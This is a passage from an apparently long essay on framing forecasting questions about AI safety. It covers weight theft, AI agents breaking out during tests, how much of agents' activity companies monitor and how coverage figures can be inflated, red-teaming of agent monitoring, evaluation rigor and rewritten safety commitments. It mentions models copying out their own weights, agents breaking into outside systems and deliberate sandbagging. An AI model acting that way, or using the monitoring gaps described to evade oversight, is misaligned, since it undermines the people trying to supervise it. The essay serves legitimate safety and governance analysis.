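| What counts | Copying by an employee; theft from a cloud provider; a model that copies out its own weights; an outside tester who takes weights that the test's rules put off limits | A way out that staff left open by mistake; a model that believed the target was simulated; a test that a contractor ran for the company |
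| What doesn't count | Training another model on the company's outputs; a break-in that reached only other data; a criminal charge with no other qualifying evidence | Visits to public web pages; attacks by customers using a released model; access that stops inside the company's own network |
| Fallback | If sources confirm the copying but not the amount, assume most of the weights. | If the date is vague, the event counts if it more likely than not happened in 2027. |

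The ruling on outputs matters because RAND treats imitating a model through its answers as a way to steal it. Without the ruling, the question could resolve Yes if a rival trained a model on Claude's replies.

If the 2026 cases had happened a year later, the weights question would have resolved No for both Cathedral and the recorder. The test question would have resolved Yes for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cathedral's AI agents wouldn't have affected the test question, since neither Anthropic nor any other company in the group was testing them.

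The question about weight theft still depends heavily on detection. The most capable attackers worry people most but are the least likely to be noticed, so the forecast will be least informative about them. Letting press reports override a company's denial helps a little, but two newspapers could get the same story wrong.

The test question can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and the question would probably have resolved No for a company that never searched. The group's forecasts therefore shouldn't be used as a safety ranking. The question also excludes cases where a model breaks out into its developer's own network. Such a breakout might be more alarming than a break-in elsewhere, but only the developer could confirm it. The question would also resolve No if an AI agent broke into a supplier's systems while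 doing routine work for the company rather than during a test.

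## Questions about oversight

If an AI agent breaks into a supplier's systems during routine work, its developer might stop it within minutes or learn of the break-in weeks later from the supplier. Which of these happens depends on oversight. The term can refer to people or other AI systems supervising what an AI system does, or to a board, trust or regulator supervising the company that runs it.

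"Will Company X strengthen its oversight in 2027?" could resolve Yes because the company assigned an engineer to check its AI agents' work, or because it added an independent director. Neither step is much evidence of the other, since a company could watch its agents closely while its board approves everything the chief executive proposes.

| | Supervision of AI systems | Oversight of the company |
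|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Staff, AI monitors | Board, committee, trust, regulator |
| What can go wrong | Nobody notices an agent's harmful action | Managers release a model that a careful board would have held back |
| Observable outcomes | Share of actions reviewed; delay before review; planted errors caught | Written powers; independent members; recorded decisions on releases; fines |

### Five things to settle about supervision

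A question about supervising AI systems has to specify which actions it covers, who or what reviews them, what share the reviewer checks, whether review comes before or after the action, and whether the reviewer can stop the action.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no general minimum for how often supervisors must do any of these things, so one with a stop button and excellent training could still look at only one decision in a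 thousand.

The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers for supervising the company's own agents. Probes first read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People respond at the end.

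| | EU rule for biometric matches | OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions? | Any action or decision based on a match | Agents' work inside the company |
| Before or after? | Before | Often after, but ideally before an incident escalates |
| What share? | All, apart from the exceptions | Depends on what one counts |
| By whom? | At least two people | AI systems first, then people |
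| Can the reviewer stop it? | Yes, by not confirming the match | Yes, if responders act in time |

A question about oversight needs to specify both the share of actions reviewed and who or what reviews them. Suppose AI monitors read 99% of an agent's actions and pass one in a thousand of those to a person. The company can truthfully say that it reviews 99% of actions, but people see only about 0.1%. A question about "review" and one about "human review" would therefore have very different answers.

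Compliance with Article 14 is a poor subject for a question about a developer's agents, because the article covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent that a company uses on its own software would not normally be one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirements take effect on December 2, 2027, for one group of high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028, for another, so a question about compliance in 2027 would cover at most the last month of the year.

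### Checking the words "under human supervision"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models.

"Under human supervision" could mean that a researcher approves every experiment before Claude runs it, or that she sets a goal on Monday and reads a summary on Friday. If a project counts as supervised whenever an employee is responsible for it, nearly all work at any company is supervised, and a claim that work was supervised would almost never be false.

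A company can accurately describe its AI-led projects as "under human supervision" even as each project gets less supervision. Suppose people at Company X spend 100 hours a week supervising such projects. If the number of projects grows from 10 to 260, the average weekly supervision per project falls from 10 hours to about 23 minutes.

To check the phrase for Anthropic, a resolver would need:

- a random sample of the work that makes up the 26%
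- records of who reviewed each piece of work, when, and for how long
- a count of how often reviewers rejected, changed or stopped something
- confirmation from someone outside Anthropic that these records are complete

Resolving a question about oversight would take records of how people oversaw Claude's work and a standard to judge them by, for example that a person approved the plan before Claude started and read the results before anyone used them. The public has neither. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would verify its safety practices and monitor figures on oversight, with about as much access as its own risk assessors. If the evaluators publish their findings, a question could rely on them.

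Even complete records might not show whether reviewers were paying attention. A reviewer who never rejects anything may be supervising an excellent AI or may have stopped reading the requests. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, discusses "approval fatigue", in which people who have approved twenty requests in a row simply approve the next one, and points out that this can weaken a control without any sign of it in a compliance report.

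One way to test whether reviewers supervise AI agents effectively is to plant mistakes. If Company X inserts 50 serious errors into its agents' work and reviewers catch 45, that is fairly good evidence of effective supervision. If they catch five, the supervision is mostly nominal, no matter how many approvals they sign. A question about the catch rate would be much more informative than one about whether a person approves each action, but few companies are likely to publish that rate without being asked.

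### What share of agents' actions does a company monitor?

A published percentage looks like an ideal basis for a question, and outsiders have already tried to estimate one. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI that focused partly on how much of its agents' activity the company monitored. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the company's stronger models through a programming interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%.

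The question "What share of its agents' activity does OpenAI monitor?" had at least two good answers, but neither quite answered it, because a monitor may not have read all the traffic that is eligible for monitoring.

Suppose Company X's agents take 10 million actions in the first quarter of 2027:

| Where the agents work | Actions | Reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 6 million | 5.94 million | 99% |
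| Programming interface | 3 million | 2.4 million | 80% |
| Researchers' own setups | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10 million | 8.34 million | 83.4% |

The numerator is the number of actions a monitor or a person reviewed, the denominator is all actions agents took inside the company, and the period is the quarter. If the question leaves any of these undefined, the company can raise its figure without supervising its agents any better.

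| What the company does | New figure |
|---|---|
| Reports only the coding tool | 99% |
| Leaves out researchers' own setups | 8.34 / 9 = 92.7% |
| Counts actions eligible for review, including everything in the coding tool and the programming interface | 9 / 10 = 90% |
| Starts counting 10 million harmless file reads as actions, all of them reviewed | 18.34 / 20 = 91.7% |
| Reports its best week | Whatever that week's figure was |

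A company that leaves out researchers' own setups is not necessarily being dishonest. It may have no reliable count of what happens there, which is also a reason to worry about those setups.

Company X could raise the figure by making its monitoring worse. Suppose its current monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions it reviews. If harmful actions are spread evenly across reviewed and unreviewed actions, the company catches 0.834 × 0.8, or about 67% of them. If it then switches to a cheaper monitor that reviews everything but catches only 40% of harmful actions, the published share rises from 83.4% to 100%, while the share of harmful actions caught falls from 67% to 40%.

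monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, keep these issues apart. They propose that evaluators working inside a company check several separate claims, including that monitors cover all internal uses of AI, that they would detect an AI system operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. Coverage is the easiest of the three to turn into a forecasting question. The claim about detection is hypothetical, so it has the same problem as a claim that a company's defenses would stop an intelligence agency. Asking what share of simulated incidents the monitors caught in a particular test avoids this.

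Coverage can also stay the same while the monitored activity becomes harder to interpret. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. In tests of leading models at the UK's AI Security Institute, many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A company that reports 99% coverage in both 2026 and 2028 may therefore have weaker supervision in 2028.

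The resolver also needs a rule for estimates that come as a range. If a question had asked whether at least 90% of the traffic through OpenAI's API was eligible for monitoring, an estimate of 75% to 94% would not have settled it, because the midpoint, 84.5%, gives a No and the upper end gives a Yes. The lower end is a sensible default for a safety question, because then a vague estimate can't help the company.

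Rein and Kaufman published their account in October 2026, but it describes the monitoring system as it stood on July 21 and earlier, and OpenAI was already changing the system. A question about coverage "in October" should therefore not count their estimate.

### Did a board risk committee measure the right thing?

A board risk committee is a standing group of directors who oversee how a company manages risk. On September 30, 2023, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked on Metaculus whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would each have created one before 2025 (*Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*). The question attracted 21 forecasters and three comments. In January 2025 it resolved Yes for OpenAI and No for the other two.

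The question was presumably meant to find out whether somebody with authority over managers would examine the risks and step in if necessary, but its title covers only whether a committee will exist. OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and its members at first included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who left it that September. A committee that includes the chief executive is a weak check on him, but it would still satisfy the title.

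OpenAI's committee seems to have real power. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), it has the final say on releasing new models, including Astra. It is harder to tell whether the committee uses that power independently. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents when the article appeared in September 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee's decisions matter more than its existence.

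The two No answers are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a committee of directors overseeing it would most naturally sit on Alphabet's board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Unveiling Key Trends in AI Shareholder Proposals* describes a 2024 shareholder proposal that asked Alphabet to state in the charter of its Audit and Compliance Committee that the committee oversees AI. If Alphabet had agreed, some readers would have said that Google DeepMind now had a risk committee, while others would have objected that the committee already existed and belonged to the parent company. Anthropic's structure is also unusual, because a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of its directors. A ranking based on the three answers would put OpenAI first, largely because of how each company is organized.

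A question about powers would have been more informative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's board would stop a dangerous release that managers wanted. She expects 70% of companies with such a board to have a risk committee, and 50% of the others. By the formula for the expected shift, learning whether the committee exists would move her belief by

2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 8.4 percentage points.

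If she asks instead about a committee with no executives and written authority to block releases, she might expect 50% and 10%. The expected shift doubles to 16.8 points.

Counting independent directors has some of the same weaknesses as counting committees. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general required the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, to add a director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of how OpenAI has carried out the agreement, notes that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". A question about whether the foundation would add the director in time would have resolved cleanly, but someone worried about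 conflicts of interest would have done better to ask whether most of the directors, at least six of the eleven, would sit only on the foundation's board.

Companies can also oversee AI without disclosing it. *AI in Focus in 2025* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that just under 14% of S&P 500 companies disclosed that their board or a committee oversaw AI, while 20% had a director with AI expertise. A company could be counted in the 14% by adding a sentence to its annual filing about oversight its board already did.

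The writer also has to specify which body is the overseer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three hold "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The answer to a question about whether "OpenAI's oversight body" will approve a model could therefore depend on which of the three is meant.

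### A finished question for each meaning

Both questions are question groups covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and forecasting on both closes on December 31, 2027.

| Part | Supervision of AI agents | Oversight of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will an outside evaluator report before July 1, 2028, that the company reviewed at least 95% of its internal AI agents' actions during a month of 2027? | Will public evidence before July 1, 2028, show that a body independent of management had the power to block the company's model releases and ruled on one in 2027? |
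| Resolution criteria | Yes if a named outside evaluator with access to the company's logs publishes a finding before July 1, 2028, that for at least 30 consecutive days in 2027 (a) the company reviewed at least 95% of the actions of all AI agents that its staff ran for work, (b) a person or a separate AI monitor reviewed each of these within 24 hours, and (c) the reviewer could stop the agent or alert someone who could. Otherwise No. | Yes if public evidence before July 1, 2028, shows that in 2027 a standing body (a) had written power to stop the company from releasing a new model, (b) had no members who worked for the company or its parent, and (c) while meeting both conditions, approved, delayed or refused at least one release before it happened. Otherwise No. |
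| Key term | An action is a command that an agent runs or a change that it makes to a file, an account or another system. Reading a file is not an action. | A release makes a new model available to customers or the public. |
| Qualifying evidence | The evaluator's own report or a summary that the evaluator has approved | A charter or other governing document for (a); for (b) and (c), a statement by the company or the body, or a regulator's report |
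| What counts | An estimate from a random sample; a range whose lower end is at least 95%; a monitor built on the same model as the agent | A committee of the parent company's board, if its power covers the company's models; approval with conditions |
| What doesn't count | Actions that were only eligible for review; a figure for one tool or team; a company figure that the evaluator repeats without checking | A body that managers can overrule; the power to appoint directors, without a power over releases; a regulator's general legal powers |
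| Fallback | If the evaluator measures requests or text processed instead of actions, use that measure. | If the body's membership changed during 2027, use its membership on the day of the ruling. |

The supervision question may well resolve No because no evaluator publishes a figure. A companion question should cover whether any outside evaluator will publish an estimate of the company's coverage for 2027. If forecasters give the companion 30% and the main question 20%, they think a published estimate would meet the standard about two-thirds of the time. Forecasters could disagree about whether an estimate will meet the 95% threshold, since the estimates for OpenAI in 2026 fell on both sides of it.

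The company question resolves Yes even if the committee approves every release after a five-minute meeting. Requiring a refusal would not fix that, because managers may not propose releases they expect the committee to refuse, so even an effective committee might never refuse one. A writer who wants to know how thorough the committee is could ask whether it will publish its reasons for a decision, including any evidence against the release.

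## Questions about the rigor of evaluations

When a board committee decides on a release, much of its evidence comes from safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Some measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Others test for bad tendencies, such as deceiving the people who run the model. Developers compare the results with the thresholds in their safety frameworks and summarize the results in system cards.

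The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, describes tests of several recent models. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered questions about 52 laboratory protocols, and OpenAI compared its score with those of 12 scientists with PhDs. In another, GPT-5.5 tried to carry out complete attacks on 15 simulated computer networks. OpenAI concluded that the model reached its High threshold for both biology and hacking, but not its Critical threshold.

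"Will Company X rigorously evaluate its next model?" has no answer until the question writer defines "rigorously". She can split its meaning into six parts.

| Part | What a resolver can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Which outside organizations tested the model, and for what | The company does all the testing itself |
| Independence | Whether the company paid the testers, and whether they could publish freely | A tester softens its findings to win the next contract |
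| Access and time | Which version the testers had, and for how long | Testers get three days with a model that refuses their questions |
| Timing | Whether testing ended before people began using the model | The results come too late to change anything |
| Publication | Whether the methods and results are public | The company publishes only its conclusion |
| Elicitation | How hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability | A weak test makes a dangerous model look safe |

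Elicitation matters because a model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass. It may refuse a dangerous request, or lack the tools it needs. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and give it software tools and several attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts is

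1 − 0.8¹² = 93%.

OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 attempts, while Anthropic reported a single-attempt success rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a different set of challenges. Both models solved nearly everything, so the number of attempts allowed hardly mattered here. On harder challenges, the answer to a forecasting question comparing the two companies' success rates would depend mostly on their scoring rules.

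An evaluator can also be independent in one respect but not in another. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial ties to three of the organizations it works with: METR and the US and British governments' AI testing bodies. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models and says that no payment depends on the results. But testers need its approval to publish their findings before a release, and it has the final say over what goes into its system cards.

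### Would leading labs have their models evaluated?

Metaculus has asked forecasters at least two questions about evaluations. *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (sandman, 2025) covers a single year. In an older question group, Metaculus asked, "Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior before 2026?" In October 2025, the forecasts were 20% for Google DeepMind, 4% for Microsoft and 3% for xAI.

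The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected what companies had reported about outside testing by late 2025. Google DeepMind had paid outside organizations to test Gemini 2.5 Pro for hacking, for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for other risks. At least one of them had access for more than three weeks, with the safety filters off. xAI said in a survey answer that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 and had given a tester more than five weeks. Neither company named its testers.

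Here is how four possible criteria would have resolved on that evidence, with OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison:

| What a Yes requires | Google DeepMind | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says outsiders tested a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company names them | No | No | Yes |
| An outside tester publishes its own full report | No | No | Yes |
| Outside tests end before broad use inside the company | Not stated | Yes | No |

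Read literally, the title requires only what the top row describes, and arguably less, since a company that tests its own model has also had it evaluated. On that reading, the question about Google DeepMind would have resolved Yes. The 20% forecast makes sense only if forecasters expected a Yes to require much more than the title suggests, such as a named tester or a published report. Anyone who read only the title and the forecast would have concluded that Google DeepMind probably didn't test for dangerous behavior. The 3% forecast for xAI is easier to excuse because the evidence was a survey answer, not a published safety report.

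Microsoft's 4% is harder to interpret, partly because the institute did not assess Microsoft as a developer. Microsoft builds its own models but also sells access to OpenAI's, so "their models" could include GPT-5, which outsiders had tested thoroughly. The institute lists Microsoft's own red team, a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses, among GPT-5's testers.

The title also doesn't specify what kind of exercise counts as an evaluation. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with companies including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but a pilot might examine a company's procedures more than any one model.

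### Any frontier model, released without a third party

Metaculus forecasters have become steadily more pessimistic on the question about 2029. In June 2025 they gave a 51% chance that some frontier model would come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Their forecast rose to 60% by October and 75% by June 2026. In June 2026 they also gave an 11% chance on a related question about safety research at the start of 2030, *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab*.

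Both forecasts depend heavily on how many companies count as "frontier", because a single careless company can resolve the "any" question Yes and the "every" question No. If each company independently has a 90% chance of getting all its models evaluated, the chance that at least one model is not evaluated is 27% with three companies and 61% with nine.

The choice would already have mattered in 2026. The Future of Life Institute looked at nine companies' flagship models that June.

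| Companies that count as "frontier" | Did any flagship lack a third-party evaluation? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | No |
| The same, plus Meta and xAI | Unclear, because xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 is silent |
| All nine companies | Probably yes, because Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release |

Other writers have tried to define "frontier". The draft question *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging*, about models that deliberately underperform in tests, covers five named companies. It counts any model they release that they market as their flagship or that outsiders estimate was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, instead counts a model as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognized index. For a lab that deliberately releases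 nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, it relies on press reports and independent experts. The list of named companies is easier to apply, but by 2029 it may leave out the most important one.

A question that uses the term "third-party" also needs a list of accepted evaluators or a rule for deciding who counts. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so many readers would not accept its red team as a third party for GPT-5. Z.ai had a Chinese government ministry's academy test an earlier model, partly for "general safety issues", which may not include dangerous capabilities. The sandbagging question accepts findings from only four outside auditors, including the US AI Safety Institute, which had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation when the question was drafted in early 2026. Even a short list therefore needs a rule about successors.

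"Released" could mean available to anyone or only to a few approved customers. Companies also update models often, and a strict reader might want a new evaluation for every update. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind refers readers to its report on Gemini 3 Pro for details of the testing.

The largest gap in the 2029 question is internal use of models. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. The question would ignore this early use, as well as any more capable model that was never released. A writer who cares about these cases can replace "released" with "released or made available to at least 100 of the company's employees", though outsiders will rarely know when a model reaches that many employees.

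A Yes requires evidence that nobody evaluated a model, but some testing stays private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers evaluations since November 2023, but OpenAI says that some government testers prefer not to publish their full findings. The criteria should specify whether to assume that no evaluation took place if none is reported. This assumption is reasonable for large American developers, because their transparency reports must cover outside evaluators. The Metaculus question is scheduled to resolve on January 15, 2030, which leaves two weeks for evidence to emerge about a model released on the last day of 2029.

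### Forecasting a grade

A question writer could avoid these definitions by asking what grade a third party will give a company. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most obvious source of such grades. In the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. The area most closely related to the rigor of evaluations, Risk Assessment, has six indicators: tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI model.

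| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Grades are quick to check, and the reviewers do work that no resolver has time for. Reviewers can also notice problems that the question writer didn't think of. One reviewer, for example, complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't explain how they choose which risks to test for.

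Someone forecasting a grade also has to predict who the reviewers will be and how they will grade. Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, and not all of them grade every area. Suppose four people grade a company's risk assessment, and one who gave it a B (3.0) leaves. If her replacement gives the same work a D (1.0), the average falls by half a point, which is more than the difference between a C+ and a C. The panel gained a new member in 2026 but otherwise changed little.

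An overall grade also covers much besides testing, including military contracts, watermarks, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Even the grade can be ambiguous. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the index's tables but a C+ in one passage of the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C, which fits the scoring, since OpenAI had 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The question "Will OpenAI get at least a C+?" could have led to a dispute over how to resolve it. A question about the numerical score would not have had this problem.

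Other rating schemes assess the rigor of evaluations less directly. The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks, which are plans for testing rather than tests. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose, so a company could score well by fully describing a weak test. Raters can also stop updating their ratings. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index listed two related trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, that nobody had updated since September 2025.

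The appendix is probably the most useful part of the index for a question writer. In it, the institute sets out the evidence for each company and indicator before anyone grades it, so a resolver can use that evidence and ignore the grades.

### A six-item checklist

Published standards offer some help with the wording. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) links to STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations. The EU's code of practice lists what outside evaluators should get, including adequate time, computing power, past test results, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. "Adequate" is too vague for a forecasting question, so the checklist below sets a number of days.

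Each item counts only if the company or a tester has publicly reported it. The scores for two models from 2026 rely on the Future of Life Institute's summaries of the system cards and of the companies' survey answers.

| Item | Requirement | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tester | Named outside organizations tested the model in at least two of these areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, loss of control | Yes | Yes |
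| 2. Independence | At least one of them took no payment and could publish its pre-release findings without the company's approval | No | No |
| 3. Access and time | Outside testers had a version without the usual refusals or filters, and at least one had access to the model for 14 days | No | Yes |
| 4. Timing | Outside testers finished before broad use inside the company began | No | No |
| 5. Publication | The company published methods and numerical results for tests in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research | Yes | Yes |
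| 6. Elicitation | In at least one of those areas, testers gave tools to a version that doesn't refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 3 | 4 |

The timing item refers to internal use because almost any system card would pass an item about public release. Companies usually publish the card on release day, so the tests it reports were done before release. The internal-use item can be met, since Meta reported that outside tests of its Muse Spark model ended before broad internal use.

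Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower more because of missing information than because of known failings. The UK AI Security Institute tested it for hacking and for signs of misalignment, but Anthropic did not specify how long the testers had or whether they finished before broad internal use. If Anthropic had reported the same access as OpenAI, the two models would have tied. The checklist therefore measures both rigor and disclosure, as do most questions about private practices.

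The checklist leaves out two of the institute's indicators because no company would have met them, so they can't yet be used to tell companies apart. None reported an independent review of its evaluations, and none ran a human uplift trial for its flagship model in the index. Uplift trials would still make a good separate question. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7, so forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether it will run any for its next model.

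Under the access item, a company could also lose a point for rigor because it locked down its models to prevent theft. Open Philanthropy notes that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access and that stricter security will make access harder.

### The finished question

This question group covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Forecasting on each company closes when it releases the model in question, or on December 31, 2027, if it hasn't released one by then.

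| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Will public evidence before July 1, 2028, show that the company's first flagship model of 2027 met at least five of six requirements for rigorous safety evaluation? |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if public evidence that appears before July 1, 2028, shows that the model met at least five of the six items in the checklist. Otherwise No. |
| Key term | The flagship is the first model that the company opens to the general public in 2027 and describes as its most capable public model. |
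| Qualifying evidence | The system card; other public statements by the company, including published survey answers; a report by an outside tester |
| What counts | Tests of a pre-release version of the same model; a tester that received free use of the model but no money; a tester that chooses to leave out dangerous details |
| What doesn't count | Tests of an earlier model; a tester that owns part of the company, or that the company partly owns; permission to publish only after the company has removed what it likes |
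| Fallback | If the evidence doesn't address an item, the model fails that item. If the company releases no flagship in 2027, the resolver annuls its part of the question. |

The threshold decides how much forecasters can disagree. Suppose a forecaster thinks it 75% likely that OpenAI's next flagship will meet the four items that GPT-5.5 met. She gives the independence item a 15% chance and the timing item 25%, and treats all of these as independent. The chance that OpenAI keeps the four and adds at least one more is

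0.75 × (1 − 0.85 × 0.75) = 27%.

With a threshold of four, her forecast would be at least 75%, and with six it would be about 3%. A threshold of five focuses the question on whether OpenAI will either let a tester publish freely or finish outside testing before its staff start using the model widely, two changes it could make but hasn't.

The yes-or-no answer misses some improvements, since a company that goes from three items to four still gets a No. Asking how many of the six items the model will meet would capture that change. Either version would need a trial in which several people score the same system card separately, because they may interpret terms such as "broad use" differently.

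The equal weights are arbitrary, and a company could meet all six items without testing for every danger. For example, the index's appendix lists no tests of manipulation for GPT-5.5. A writer who worries about AI systems manipulating people could add manipulation to the areas in the publication item, which would lower GPT-5.5's total to three.

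## Questions about company commitments that may be rewritten

Unlike a question writer's own checklist, a company's safety framework can change at any time while a question is open. This makes it harder to write a resolvable question about whether companies will keep their safety promises, which is one of the questions people most want answered.

A contributor to the forum LessWrong tried to write a question about whether AI companies would renege on explicit safety commitments, as a rough measure of how far to trust them, but many of the commitments were too vague to break. Google DeepMind listed security measures that "may" be applied to its models. OpenAI wrote that it would "focus our efforts as a company" on the safety problems if a model reached Critical risk, and would continue making the model more capable only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. Anthropic committed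 to security that would make non-state attackers "unlikely" to steal its models' weights, without defining how unlikely or who would judge.

The contributor proposed four questions instead:

- By the end of 2025, will Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have appointed as many directors as it is allowed to, including two with technical expertise in AI safety or security, with no credible reports that employees don't know when the board could fire the chief executive?
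- If Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI develops a model by the end of 2026 that would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, will at least one company with such a model renege on a material safety commitment by the end of 2027?
- By the end of 2028, will US law require outside tests of some AI systems, and forbid the release of any that reach a dangerous threshold until they pass further tests?
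- If so, will the law also require tests for whether a system deliberately deceives its evaluators?

The trust question is mostly easy to check, because companies announce new directors. Its last condition is weaker because a lack of news reports counts toward a Yes, so a company whose employees never talk to reporters is more likely to get one.

The question about reneging is closest to the original idea, but it depends on what a model would do "if tested". Under one of the contributor's tests, a model meets the threshold if a non-expert creates a known biological or chemical threat with its help and a similar person without it fails. No responsible company would let that experiment finish, so a resolver would probably never learn whether the condition was met.

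### What counts as reneging

The LessWrong definition of reneging is useful even without that condition. It covers actions that a framework introduces with "will", "shall" or "commit to" and treats as a baseline or a requirement for continued development, deployment or key security. A company reneges on such a commitment in either of two ways:

- It fails to carry out the commitment, according to credible evidence from the company, the press, a government body or a recognized auditor.
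- It formally retracts or weakens the commitment, which a resolver can check by comparing the old and new documents.

The resolver reads both in the way most lenient to the company. For example, Anthropic would count as reneging on its promise about theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft "not unlikely" and the company then did not try to improve its security.

Counting a formal weakening of a commitment as a violation makes the question much easier to resolve, because companies usually publish their revisions and hide their failures. It also prevents a company from avoiding a violation by deleting a promise just before breaking it. The drawback is that the question resolves the same way for a company that openly revises a commitment as for one that secretly breaks it.

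Companies also often weaken their commitments. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists examples from three successive updates. In October 2024, the company dropped a commitment to protect models at its lower security standard against distillation, or training another model on their outputs. In March 2025, it decided not to keep a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and few readers would call all three changes broken promises. But if any one of them is enough to resolve a question as Yes, forecasts will mostly reflect how often Anthropic edits its policy.

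### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The change of February 24, 2026, was much larger. According to GovAI, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes measures the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risks low, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

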